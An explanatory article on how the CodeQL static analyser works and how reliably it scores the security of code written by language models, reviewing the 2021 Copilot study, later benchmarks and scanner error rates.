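# CodeQL as a scorer of security in code written by language models

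## How CodeQL finds weaknesses in source code

CodeQL is a program from GitHub, the code-hosting company, that searches source code for known kinds of security weakness. Software teams run it on their own projects. Since *Asleep at the Keyboard?* applied it to code written by GitHub's assistant Copilot in 2021, researchers have also used it to grade code written by language models. They ask a model for programs, run CodeQL on each one and count the programs in which it finds no weaknesses.

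CodeQL is attractive as a scorer because a model can write thousands of short programs in an afternoon, far faster than a security expert can read them. Companies face the same backlog. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* that 40% of 200 surveyed senior security and technology leaders chose the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. A scanner costs little per program and returns the same labels for the same code as long as its version and settings stay fixed. Since October 2025, GitHub's Copilot coding agent has also scanned its own output with CodeQL and tried to fix the code when a check flags a problem.

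CodeQL does static analysis, which examines code for faults without running it. It labels most of its security findings with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weakness types maintained by the non-profit MITRE. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection. Like any such tool, CodeQL can report safe code as vulnerable (a false positive) or miss vulnerable code (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the tool flags. If 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable and a scanner flags 30 programs, 24 of them correctly, its precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/40, or 60%.

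### From source files to alerts

According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, an analysis has three steps: creating a database from the code, running queries against it, and interpreting the results.

A component called an extractor creates the database by turning each source file into rows in relational tables. For a compiled language such as C, the extractor monitors the normal build. Each time the compiler processes a file, the extractor copies the file and records its syntax, its types and what each name refers to. For an interpreted language such as Python, the extractor works directly on the source files. A test of generated C code therefore usually needs programs that compile, while Python code can be added to the database without being run.

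A CodeQL database holds three views of a program. The abstract syntax tree records how statements and expressions nest, the control flow graph records the orders in which statements can execute, and the data flow graph records which places in the program each value can reach. The database for a Java program, for example, has one table with a row for every expression and another with a row for every statement. Each database covers a single language, so a project that mixes Python and JavaScript needs two.

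A query is a short program in CodeQL's own language, QL, that describes a pattern and finds its matches in those tables. The security company Trail of Bits, in its CodeQL guide *Advanced usage*, compares QL's definitions to Java and its queries to SQL. This complete query finds every Python exception handler that does not name the exception it catches:

```
import python

from ExceptStmt handler
where not exists(handler.getType())
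select handler, "This handler catches every exception."
```

The `from` line ranges over all exception handlers in the database, the `where` line keeps those with no exception type, and the `select` line gives the location and message to report. Queries for security weaknesses have the same structure, though many use large libraries that model web frameworks and databases.

In the last step, CodeQL turns each match into an alert. Some alerts point to a single location with a message, while others show a path, which GitHub's *CodeQL glossary* describes as a pair of locations between which information can flow. An alert's CWE number comes from a tag that the query's author wrote, so every alert from one query has the same number or numbers. Maintainers sometimes change these tags. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026) records that in August 2026 a C/C++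 query for memory allocated by one method and freed by another moved from CWE-401 (memory leaks) to CWE-762 (mismatched memory routines). The query still matched the same code, but a researcher who counts only CWE-401 alerts would no longer count its alerts.

### Following untrusted data

Many of the best-known weaknesses, such as SQL injection, arise when an operation uses data from an attacker without checking that it is safe. CodeQL looks for these weaknesses by taint tracking. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, such as a parameter in a web request. A sink is a place where that data can do harm, such as the text of a database command. CodeQL marks data from a source as tainted and follows the mark through assignments, string operations and function calls. A sanitiser is an operation that makes the data safe, so CodeQL removes the mark there. If tainted data reaches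 a sink, the query reports an alert. *Must Learn CodeQL* (Trent, 2026) notes that the tracking can continue across several functions and files.

The following web handler, written with the Python framework Flask, looks up a user by name:

```python
import sqlite3
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    db = sqlite3.connect("app.db")
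    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return {"rows": db.cursor().execute(query).fetchall()}
```

A visitor who sends `' OR '1'='1` as the name changes the meaning of the command, and the handler returns every user in the table. CodeQL's Python query for SQL injection, `py/sql-injection`, reports this flaw because `request.args` is a source, the joined string is tainted too, and the first argument of `execute` is a sink.

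The standard repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately:

```python
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return {"rows": db.cursor().execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()}
```

CodeQL now reports no SQL injection. The name is still tainted, but the sink is the first argument of `execute`, and the name goes into the second, which the database treats purely as data.

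The next version has the original unsafe string in a function of its own:

```python
import sqlite3

def find_user(name):
    db = sqlite3.connect("app.db")
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.cursor().execute(query).fetchall()
```

The SQL injection query reports nothing here because nothing in the file is a source. By default, CodeQL does not treat an ordinary function parameter as untrusted. Its libraries model sources API by API, and a parameter is a source only if one of those models covers it. In a C++ example from Trail of Bits, a user makes CodeQL treat data from the network function `boost::asio::read_until` as untrusted by adding an entry that names the library, the function and the argument that receives the data. For a new project, the company recommends first listing the sources and sinks that CodeQL finds, then adding models if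 the list looks incomplete.

A parameter becomes a source when a framework fills it with outside data and someone has modelled that framework. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) describes one such addition. Angular, a framework for web interfaces, lets developers mark a method as the handler for messages from other browser windows, and since that release CodeQL has recognised the method's `event` parameter as a source. No framework fills the `name` parameter of `find_user`, and nothing in the file calls the function, so CodeQL has no taint to follow. If the same database contained a Flask handler that passed `request.args` to `find_user`, CodeQL could trace the path from the handler to `find_user` and report it.

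Whether the missing alert is a false negative depends on how the function will be used. If a program only ever calls `find_user` with fixed names, an attacker can't exploit it. Most reviewers would still reject the function, since the next programmer to call it may well pass in user input. This matters when grading generated code, because models are often asked for a single function. A prompt for a complete Flask handler produces code with a source that CodeQL can start from, but a prompt for "a function that finds a user by name" may not, in which case CodeQL raises no alert for the same carelessly built string.

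This blind spot has exceptions. One Python query looks for unsafe shell commands built from "library input", meaning data that other programs pass into a package. The official Python table lists no similar query for SQL. Many other queries need no source. The line itself shows a web request that skips certificate validation, a call to a broken cipher, and some C errors, such as a buffer with no room for the terminating zero. The missing source in short generated snippets therefore mainly affects the detection of injection and similar flaws.

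Sinks and sanitisers also depend on what the maintainers have modelled, and the models keep changing. The July 2026 release added a method of the Java web framework Spring as a sink for server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests of the attacker's choosing. GitHub warned that the change might produce more alerts. The same release included source and sink models, generated by a language model, for the Java library Apache POI. The August release stopped treating Java's `File.getName()` as a complete sanitiser for file paths, because the method does not remove the `..` component that lets an attacker climb to a parent directory. Until then, code that relied on the method could pass the path query and still be open to attack.

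### Query suites and the precision tag

A query suite is a named set of queries that run together, and the results depend on the choice of suite as well as on the code. GitHub's *CodeQL query suites* describes the two that come with its standard setup. The default suite contains queries that GitHub considers highly precise, with few false positives. The security-extended suite adds queries of somewhat lower precision and severity, so it may return more false positives. A third suite, security-and-quality, also includes queries about maintainability and reliability. One of its C and C++ queries, listed in GitHub's *CodeQL query help for C and C++*, flags blocks with too many statements, which is a matter of style rather than security. Users can also write their own suites.

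Across all languages, the July 2026 release had 497 security queries in the default suite, covering 170 CWEs. The extended suite added 131 queries and 32 CWEs. An earlier release, version 2.21.3, had 452 default queries covering 168 CWEs, by GitHub's count. The default suite had gained 45 queries but only two CWEs, so most of the added queries look for weaknesses that the suite already covered for at least one language.

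Whether a query belongs in the default suite depends partly on its precision tag, a line in the query's header with a value such as "medium" or "high". The tag is an estimate by the people who write and maintain the query. Unlike the statistical measure of the same name defined above, it does not report the share of correct alerts in a test, whether on code written by language models or on any other code. Maintainers revise the tag by hand. In version 2.21.3, they raised a C# query about comparing floating-point numbers from medium to high. In September 2025, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.23.1 adds support for Java 25, TypeScript 5.9 and Swift 6.1.3* (2025), they lowered several queries from high to medium, including one about suspicious additions with `sizeof`, and moved them to the extended suite. GitHub told users of the default suite that all existing alerts from those queries would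 close, even though the code behind the alerts had not changed. Repeating a CodeQL result therefore requires knowing both the version and the suite that produced it.

### What CWE coverage means

GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* lists 129 CWEs. That figure overstates the range of weaknesses that an ordinary scan can detect, for reasons that GitHub's *CodeQL CWE coverage* explains. CWEs form a hierarchy, with specific categories beneath general ones. GitHub assigns each security query one or more specific CWEs and claims coverage for those and all their ancestors. The single query `py/sql-injection` therefore appears under CWE-89 and the broader categories CWE-943, CWE-74 and CWE-707. The list also includes experimental queries and checks for unused variables and unreachable code.

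The lists of queries in the default and extended suites give a narrower count. GitHub's *C and C++ queries for CodeQL analysis* lists 87 queries with 73 CWEs, many of them about memory, buffers and integer overflow. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis*, in the edition for an older version of the company's server product, lists 48 queries with 51 CWEs. The Python coverage table has 129, which can mislead anyone who designs a test from it. For example, the table has a row for hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), but the query behind that row is not in the list for the two suites, so running either suite as listed would produce no alerts from that query, even on programs full of hard-coded passwords.

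Even a CWE with a query in the default suite may be only partly covered. GitLab, a competing code host with its own scanner, gives the example of path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder. A scanner that detects the relative form, CWE-23, detects only part of the general category, CWE-22. GitLab leaves parent categories out of its own table, so its totals and GitHub's are not comparable. The covered portion can be small. For Python, CWE-285, improper authorisation, has only two queries, one for misuse of PAM, a login system on Linux, and one for files with overly broad permissions.

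Neither would detect the most common kind of authorisation mistake in a web application. For example, a handler might take an invoice number from the request, fetch the invoice with a properly parameterised query and return it to whoever asked. If invoices are private, the handler also needs to check that this one belongs to the logged-in user. Nothing in the code shows that a check is missing, because the same lines would be correct for a public catalogue, and CodeQL's database doesn't record what the application is for. The Python coverage table has no row for missing authorisation (CWE-862), incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), access to other people's records through a changed identifier (CWE-639) or missing authentication (CWE-306). The C and C++ list has no query for CWE-862 either.

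Faulty business logic is hard to detect for the same reason. Code that lets a shop accept an order for minus three items may break an unwritten rule without containing any dangerous operation. Other flaws depend on files outside the analysis. CodeQL has a query for Flask applications that run in debug mode, but a deployment file can also switch on a dangerous setting. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) lists PHP, Dockerfiles, shell scripts and Terraform configuration, which describes cloud infrastructure, among the languages and formats that CodeQL does not cover. Flaws that span several components are also difficult, because CodeQL builds a separate database for each language and cannot directly follow a path from a browser's JavaScript to a server's Python. Pogorelec notes that some problems become apparent only under production traffic or when code interacts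 with other services.

GitHub now sells a second scanner, AI Scan, aimed at part of this gap. It uses an AI agent to explore a repository, and according to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), it also finds issues that rule-based analysis can miss in languages CodeQL already covers. Pogorelec lists business logic flaws among its targets. GitHub treats AI Scan's findings on pull requests as advisory, so they cannot fail the code scanning check or block a merge.

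## From alerts to a score: the 2021 Copilot study and its successors

To turn CodeQL's alerts into a score for a model, a researcher has to decide what to ask the model for, which alerts to count and what number to divide by. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made these decisions for a test of GitHub Copilot, which was then in technical preview. Many later studies started from their procedure.

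### The 2021 procedure

The team wrote three scenarios for each weakness it tested from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Each scenario is a short, incomplete program that a careless completion would give the weakness being tested. The starting code does not contain that weakness, so the result depends on what Copilot adds. One scenario has C code that generates three random numbers and a comment with the instruction to convert them to strings. Copilot's top suggestion wrote each number into a 32-character buffer. The printed number can be longer than that, so the program may write past the end of the buffer (CWE-787).

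The researchers requested 25 completions per scenario and inserted each into the starting code. A script repaired trivial syntax errors, such as a missing brace. They then dropped duplicates and any program that still did not compile or parse. Where possible, they used CodeQL to scan the remaining programs for the target CWE only, with built-in or custom queries. They then calculated the percentage of valid programs that were vulnerable. In the number-conversion scenario, CodeQL flagged 9 of the 19 valid programs, or 47%.

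Several rules kept the count low. In an SQL injection scenario, only SQL injection counted, even if a login function also stored passwords badly. When Copilot built an SQL command unsafely but stopped before the line that would run it, the researchers marked the code as safe, even though the obvious next line would have made it vulnerable. They also assumed that any nonexistent function a completion called, such as `construct_sql()`, was safe.

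The 2021 Copilot study did not check whether the code worked. If a prompt asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot wrote code to update one, the mistake did not affect whether the code was labeled vulnerable. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing harmless programs that ignored the request.

### What the 40% consists of

Across 89 scenarios, Copilot produced 1,689 valid programs, of which about 40% were vulnerable. That figure combines three experiments:

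| Experiment | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Who labelled the programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) | CodeQL (40 scenarios), the researchers (14) |
| Variations on one SQL prompt | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) | CodeQL |
| Hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) | The researchers |

CodeQL does not support Verilog, a language for describing circuits, so the researchers checked all of those programs themselves. They also checked for software weaknesses that depend on the programmer's intentions, such as the upload of "dangerous" file types. Totals from the paper's tables show that CodeQL checked 1,221 programs from 57 scenarios and marked 499 (41%) as vulnerable, while the researchers checked 468 programs from 32 scenarios and marked 186 (40%). The similar percentages don't show whether CodeQL and the researchers would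 agree on a given program, because they checked different ones.

The 44% in the main experiment is also an average over very different tasks. Half of the C programs were vulnerable, against 38% of the Python programs. The share was 19% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page includes an attacker's input without making it safe, and 60% for path traversal. A test with more path traversal tasks would have produced a worse score for the same Copilot.

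The researchers left out seven of the 25 weaknesses:

- **Missing authorisation (CWE-862)** and **incorrect default permissions (CWE-276)**, which they considered faults of a system's design or installation rather than of particular lines of code.
- **Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352)** and **server-side request forgery (CWE-918)**, which they thought required an examination of several components together.
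- **Unsafe references in XML files (CWE-611)**, which needed too much surrounding code to judge.
- **Improper authentication (CWE-287)**, which was too vague for a concrete scenario.
- **Command injection (CWE-77)**, the parent of two weaknesses already in the test.

Some of these reasons are out of date; for example, CodeQL now has queries for server-side request forgery. Missing authorisation is still hard for CodeQL to detect, so excluding it removed a type of mistake for which a CodeQL-based score would have meant little.

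The choice of scenarios also suited CodeQL. Of the 54 in the main experiment, 28 came from CodeQL's own examples and documentation, 9 from MITRE's and 17 from the researchers. The team preferred CodeQL's examples because they were ready for evaluation with CodeQL. The fit between tasks and queries makes the labels easier to trust, but it gives little idea of how CodeQL would perform on code from tasks that weren't chosen with its queries in mind. Because every scenario invites a particular mistake, the 40% does not mean that 40% of the code people accepted from Copilot was vulnerable.

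### One task, seventeen prompts

In the SQL experiment, the researchers kept the task fixed and changed the text around it. The control prompt was a Python file with an unfinished function meant to remove an email address from all subscriptions in a database. The file also contained a Flask handler that passed this function an address from a web request, the source CodeQL needs to trace an injection. Copilot produced 25 valid completions, and 6 were vulnerable.

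The researchers then made one change at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 |
| Name a well-known Python developer as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Name the study's lead author as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Misspell words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 |
| Add "in a secure manner" to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| Add another database function, written safely | 0 of 18 |
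| Add another database function, written unsafely | 17 of 18 |

Many of the small differences could easily be chance. An increase from 6 vulnerable programs to 10 doesn't show that asking for security made Copilot less secure, and the researchers warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. The difference between the last two rows is much larger. With the same model, task and scanner, the share of vulnerable programs went from 0% to 94% depending on one neighbouring function. Copilot continued code in the style of what came before it, so a model like this will score better on a benchmark whose starting files contain careful code than on one whose files contain careless code.

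### The 2023 replication

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot and found 112 vulnerable programs among 411 valid ones (27%). In the original study, 219 of 571 Python programs were vulnerable (38%). The replication gives the original share as 36.5% because its table lists 1 vulnerable program out of 22 for a scenario about hard-coded credentials, where the original paper has 11 out of 21.

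CodeQL had changed as well as Copilot. The original study used version 2.5.7 and the replication used 2.12.4. Custom queries from the original no longer worked with the newer version, so Majdinasab and colleagues substituted other queries for the same CWEs. In the four affected scenarios, three about hard-coded credentials and one about unpacking an archive, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 30 of 72 to 0 of 53. Some of that fall may be real, since GitHub had added a filter to Copilot in February 2023 that targeted hard-coded credentials and path injection, among other flaws. Running the same queries on both sets of programs would have shown how much of the fall was real.

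The manual labels also changed. In three scenarios about storing passwords, the original researchers marked programs as vulnerable if they used a weak hashing algorithm, such as MD5. The researchers who replicated the study did not consider the algorithm's strength. The number of programs marked as vulnerable in these scenarios fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46.

Without those seven scenarios, the vulnerable share is 34% in the original (149 of 438) and 35% in the replication (109 of 312), so the improvement disappears. But these percentages give more weight to scenarios with more valid programs, and the number of valid programs per scenario changed between the two studies. One authentication scenario had 10 in the original and 32 in the replication, 19 of them vulnerable. If each of the 22 remaining scenarios counts equally, the share falls from 36% to 27%. Copilot probably improved on many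 of these tasks, but in the scenarios about loading untrusted YAML data, the vulnerable share rose from 29% to 61%. The headline drop of 11 percentage points is therefore a poor measure of how Copilot itself changed.

### New prompts and the security rate

The 2021 scenarios are unfinished files, which suited a code completion tool, but chat models usually receive requests in ordinary language. In *LLMSecEval*, Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) converted the scenarios into such requests. They took three working Copilot completions for each of the 54 main scenarios and had Codex, the OpenAI model family behind Copilot, describe what each program did. After discarding unusable descriptions and editing the rest, they had 150 prompts covering 18 CWEs. The prompts don't specify a programming language. The dataset also includes a secure Python solution for every prompt, checked with CodeQL.

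Converting a program into a prompt can carry over the program's flaw. One source program was meant to redirect visitors only to addresses on example.com, but its check accepted other addresses that contained that name. The prompt made from it asks for a regular expression that matches any URL containing "example.com". A model that follows this prompt writes the insecure check, so a scanner's alert partly reflects the prompt. Tony and colleagues removed explicit warnings about vulnerabilities from the descriptions, but 85 of the 150 prompts came from vulnerable programs, so there may be other such cases.

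SecurityEval, a dataset by Siddiq and Santos, is broader and uses only Python. It has 121 tasks, according to *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), and covers 69 CWEs, according to *SALLM* (2023), which describes the prompts as function signatures with their documentation and imports. That is fewer than two tasks per CWE on average, which gives little evidence about any single one. The list of Python suite queries described earlier includes only 51 CWEs, so at least 18 of SecurityEval's 69 had no query with their number, and a program with one of those weaknesses could pass CodeQL because no query checked for it.

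Other researchers used the 2021 procedure to measure attempts to make models safer. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), by He and Vechev, describes SVEN, which steers a model towards secure or insecure code by adding a small trained component and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The evaluation samples 25 completions per scenario, removes duplicates and invalid programs, and runs a CodeQL query written for the target weakness. It reports the security rate, the share of valid programs that the query does not flag. The 2021 study reported the share that was flagged, so 44% vulnerable corresponds to a security rate of 56%. SVEN's training data covers nine CWEs. As in 2021, the choice of weaknesses depended partly on which ones could be evaluated automatically.

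He, Vero and colleagues (2024) also used CodeQL to score generated code in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. Their method, SafeCoder, trains a model on pairs of secure and insecure programs alongside ordinary instruction data. On 60 scenarios, the trained models wrote secure code about 90% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than the same models without SafeCoder. The training pairs came from code changes on GitHub that appeared to fix a vulnerability, and the team used CodeQL to confirm each fix. CodeQL therefore helped select the training data and also scored the results. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the patterns that CodeQL detects without becoming equally good at avoiding other forms of the same weaknesses. A different scanner or human reviewers could test how far the gain extends.

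### What the scoring rule changes

Several studies from 2026 count any finding, not just those for a single target. In *The Language of Security* (2026), Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues gave the LLMSecEval prompts to three open models and scanned the answers with CodeQL's default suite. They counted a program as vulnerable if it had at least one alert with a CWE number. With the original prompts and all three models combined, they counted 39% of the Python programs as vulnerable, 8% of the Java programs and 1% of the C programs.

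| Study | Findings that count | What the score reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Target CWE only, found by CodeQL or by hand | Vulnerable share of distinct valid programs |
| *Large Language Models for Code* | Target CWE only, found by CodeQL | Secure share of distinct valid programs |
| Cicalese and colleagues | Any CWE from CodeQL's default suite | Vulnerable share of programs that CodeQL could analyse |

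The Python figure is almost the same as the 38% from 2021, but the two measure different things. A model might write a web handler that looks up a user with a safe, parameterised query and then puts the user's name into the page without escaping it. This program counts as secure in an SQL injection scenario, but as vulnerable under the any-alert rule if CodeQL reports the cross-site scripting. Longer programs also have more places where an alert can arise. Cicalese and colleagues told their models to write complete, runnable programs. Such a program might end by starting Flask in debug mode, which CodeQL has a query for, and it would then count as vulnerable whatever the task was.

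With the same queries, counting extra CWEs can only raise the vulnerable share. But the studies also used different queries. The default suite leaves out queries that GitHub considers less precise, whereas the 2021 team selected or wrote queries for each target. This may be one reason the vulnerable share for C fell from 50% in the older study to 1% in the newer one. The models, prompts and style of request also changed, so the drop is not evidence that models have nearly stopped writing unsafe C. Cicalese and colleagues attribute the gap between languages in their results to the languages' different security risks, the complexity of the programs and the rules for building them.

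The score depends just as much on which programs are counted. Suppose a model answers the same prompt 25 times, writing the same safe program 20 times and five different unsafe ones. A user has a 20% chance of receiving unsafe code, but removing duplicates leaves six programs, of which five, or 83%, are unsafe. The 2021 study and SVEN both remove duplicates, so their scores reflect the variety of a model's answers more than the risk in a single answer. The top suggestion can also differ from the rest. In a scenario about running a `ping` command, 15 of Copilot's 23 valid programs were vulnerable, but its top suggestion was safe.

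The count excludes programs that fail to build. CodeQL could analyse all 450 Python programs that the three open models wrote from the original prompts, but only 386 of the 450 Java programs. If the failed programs were more complicated than the others, the Java score may omit some of the riskiest code.

Grouping results can mislead in a similar way. Cicalese and colleagues deleted one phrase at a time from the prompts and found that deletions in later sentences were associated with more vulnerable Python code. For one model, Qwen 2.5, every program was vulnerable when the phrase came from the sixth sentence. They conclude that late phrases carry security-critical information. But only prompts with at least six sentences can lose a phrase from the sixth, and those longer prompts may have produced vulnerable programs even when intact. The statistical tests compared each group with the rest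 of the programs, but comparing the results of each shortened prompt with those of its original would have been more convincing.

Some studies report the number of vulnerabilities instead of the share of programs that contain any. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) counts 995 vulnerabilities in 567 snippets from seven tools, combining findings from CodeQL and GPT-4o. That is an average of 1.75 per snippet, but readers can't tell from it how many snippets had no findings. A tool that writes one program with ten flaws and nine with none gets the same total as a tool that writes ten programs with one flaw each.

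### Scores for newer models

The three open models in *The Language of Security* are old by late-2026 standards, and the recent tests of stronger models use other scanners. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Python tasks and counted a program as vulnerable if Semgrep, another static analysis tool, raised any alert. On average, 23% of the programs were vulnerable even when the prompt asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. The team built its test from prompts that had already led to alerts, so the rate for ordinary requests could be much lower.

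In October, the vendor Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62% for the newest models, using a scanner other than CodeQL. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The average again depends heavily on the choice of weaknesses. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the models passed 83.7% of the SQL injection tasks but only 18% of the cross-site scripting tasks.

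## How often CodeQL mislabels generated code

Researchers who report a security rate from a scanner assume that it labelled each program correctly, and they often don't test this assumption. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed nine studies of secure code generation published at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Five used CodeQL, two of them without any manual inspection of the code. Firouzi and Ghafari then labelled 1,080 model-written programs by hand and compared their labels with CodeQL's.

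### Human labels and CodeQL's labels

The programs were GPT-4o's answers to 108 Python tasks, ten per task. The tasks came from LLMSecEval and SecurityEval, and each had one target CWE from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised its code, which may have removed some of the more obvious mistakes.

One reviewer checked all 1,080 programs for the target CWE. A second reviewer independently checked 108 of them, one per task. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The other 972 labels depend mostly on one person's judgement, though a faculty expert oversaw the work.

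The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the programs. CodeQL flagged 20%, and Semgrep flagged 40%. The rows below marked "derived" are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Measure | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Programs flagged | 20% | 40% |
| Recall | 34% | 54% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% |
| Share of secure programs flagged (derived) | 11% | 32% |
| Agreement with reviewers, as stated | 61% | 65% |
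| Agreement with reviewers (derived) | 68% | 63% |

CodeQL found about 143 of 421 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 71 of 659 secure ones. Semgrep flagged nearly the right number of programs in total, but only because its errors almost cancelled out. It missed about 194 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones.

The stated agreement figures are inconsistent with the stated recall and precision, which imply that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers more often than Semgrep did. Either way, the agreement is poor. A tool that never raised an alert would have agreed with the reviewers on the 61% of programs that were secure.

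Of the programs that both tools flagged, 76% were vulnerable, but those made up only 30% of all the vulnerable programs. Even together, the tools missed about 42% of the vulnerable programs.

Both tools missed another faulty check on redirects to example.com. It tested the address with a regular expression but never checked the hostname. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could pass, although a browser would go to `evil.com`. Because the program does contain a check, finding the flaw requires working out which addresses can get past it.

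These results cover only the target CWEs. Both tools often reported other weaknesses, and the reviewers did not check whether those reports were right.

### What the errors do to a score

Firouzi and Ghafari do not calculate how such errors change a comparison between models, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. Let *p* be the true share of vulnerable programs, *R* the scanner's recall and *f* its false positive rate, which is the share of secure programs that it flags. The scanner correctly flags *pR* of all programs and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*f*, so:

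**flagged share = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*f***

With *p* = 0.39, *R* = 0.34 and *f* = 0.11, the flagged share is 0.133 + 0.067 = 0.20, which matches CodeQL's result.

If a second model writes vulnerable code 29% of the time, and CodeQL has the same error rates on its programs, CodeQL would flag 17.7% of them. A true gap of 10 percentage points between the models would appear as a gap of 2.3 points, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *R* − *f*, here 0.23.

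Random variation can easily hide a gap that small. A researcher would need about 2,300 independent programs from each model for the gap to be twice its standard error, compared with about 180 if the labels were perfect.

False positives also matter more as models improve. If 10% of a model's programs were vulnerable, CodeQL would flag about 13%, and only a quarter of the flagged programs would be vulnerable. CodeQL would still flag 11% of the programs from a model that never wrote vulnerable code.

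If *R* and *f* are known, a researcher can work backwards from the flagged share, *q*:

***p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)**

For the second model, this gives (0.177 − 0.11) / 0.23, or 29%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction fails when two models make different kinds of mistake, because CodeQL's recall differs between kinds. For example, two models might each write vulnerable code 40% of the time. The first mostly joins user input into SQL commands inside web handlers, and CodeQL finds 60% of its flaws. The second mostly writes inadequate checks, like the redirect above, and CodeQL finds 15%. With *f* at 0.11 for both, CodeQL flags 31% of the first model's programs and 13% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the average recall of 0.34 moves them further from the true 40%, to 85% and 7%.

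When a model is trained with a method such as SafeCoder, which uses CodeQL to help choose its training data, the share of its code that CodeQL flags may fall faster than the share that is actually vulnerable. A researcher who wants to correct the scores therefore needs a hand-checked sample from each model.

### Scanners that raise more alerts

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four methods for making generated code safer, including SVEN and SafeCoder, on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. It ran three scanners and unit tests on the same programs, whereas earlier studies had usually used separate tasks to measure security and to check whether the code worked.

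The scanners gave very different scores. For GPT-4o's answers to BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%. The choice of scanner could also change whether a method appeared to improve security. PromSec, which rewrites the prompt after a scanner finds a flaw, made code from two of the models safer according to Bandit but less safe according to Bearer. Because PromSec uses tools such as Bandit for its feedback, a better Bandit score is weak evidence of safer code.

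It is tempting to conclude that Bearer is the best scanner because it finds the most. But a scanner that flagged every program would find every vulnerability and tell a researcher nothing. Dai and colleagues checked a random sample by hand, using programs from the Mistral model with SVEN. They also asked two language models to judge the same programs. The text gives the sample size as 44, but the counts in the results add up to 42:

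| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 23 of 42 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 24 of 42 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 22 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 42 |

CodeQL flagged 2 programs and Qwen flagged 38, but they labelled the same number correctly and have the same *R* − *f*, 2/21. If these rates held more widely, a true gap of 10 points between models would appear as a gap of about 1 point with either judge. Llama flagged every program, so its scores would show no gap.

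Many extra alerts can come from a single rule. When the team scanned another model's BigCodeBench answers, Bearer reported CWE-327, the use of broken or risky cryptography, 200 times. Whether such an alert matters depends on what the code is for. For example, the hash function MD5 is a poor choice for storing passwords but harmless for finding duplicate photos.

### Why the recall figures differ

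CodeQL's recall was 34% in the first study and 10% in the second. The second figure comes from only 21 vulnerable programs, so the true value could plausibly be between 1% and 30%. Chance may explain much of the gap, but differences between the tests probably also lowered recall in the second study.

Firouzi and Ghafari took some of their tasks from LLMSecEval, which drew on the 2021 scenarios that suited CodeQL. Dai and colleagues tested single functions, in which CodeQL often has no source to start from. The model had also been trained with SVEN to avoid several weaknesses that CodeQL checks for, so a larger share of the remaining flaws may have been ones that CodeQL's queries don't cover. There is also no reason to expect different sets of queries to have the same recall, even on identical code.

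The human labels may be wrong too. Dai and colleagues illustrate CodeQL's misses with a task that asks for a function to run a backup script supplied by the caller and log the result. The generated function checks that the file exists and then runs this line:

```python
result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
```

They count this as command injection (CWE-78) because the function does not check the script for malicious commands, but the task is only to run the supplied script. The function passes the script's name to `bash` as a single argument in a list, so a name such as `backup.sh; rm -rf data` cannot add a second command. A malicious script would still be dangerous, but any function that did what the prompt asked would run it. It is reasonable for CodeQL not to flag the function if an administrator chooses the script, though a web service that let strangers choose it would have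 a serious flaw.

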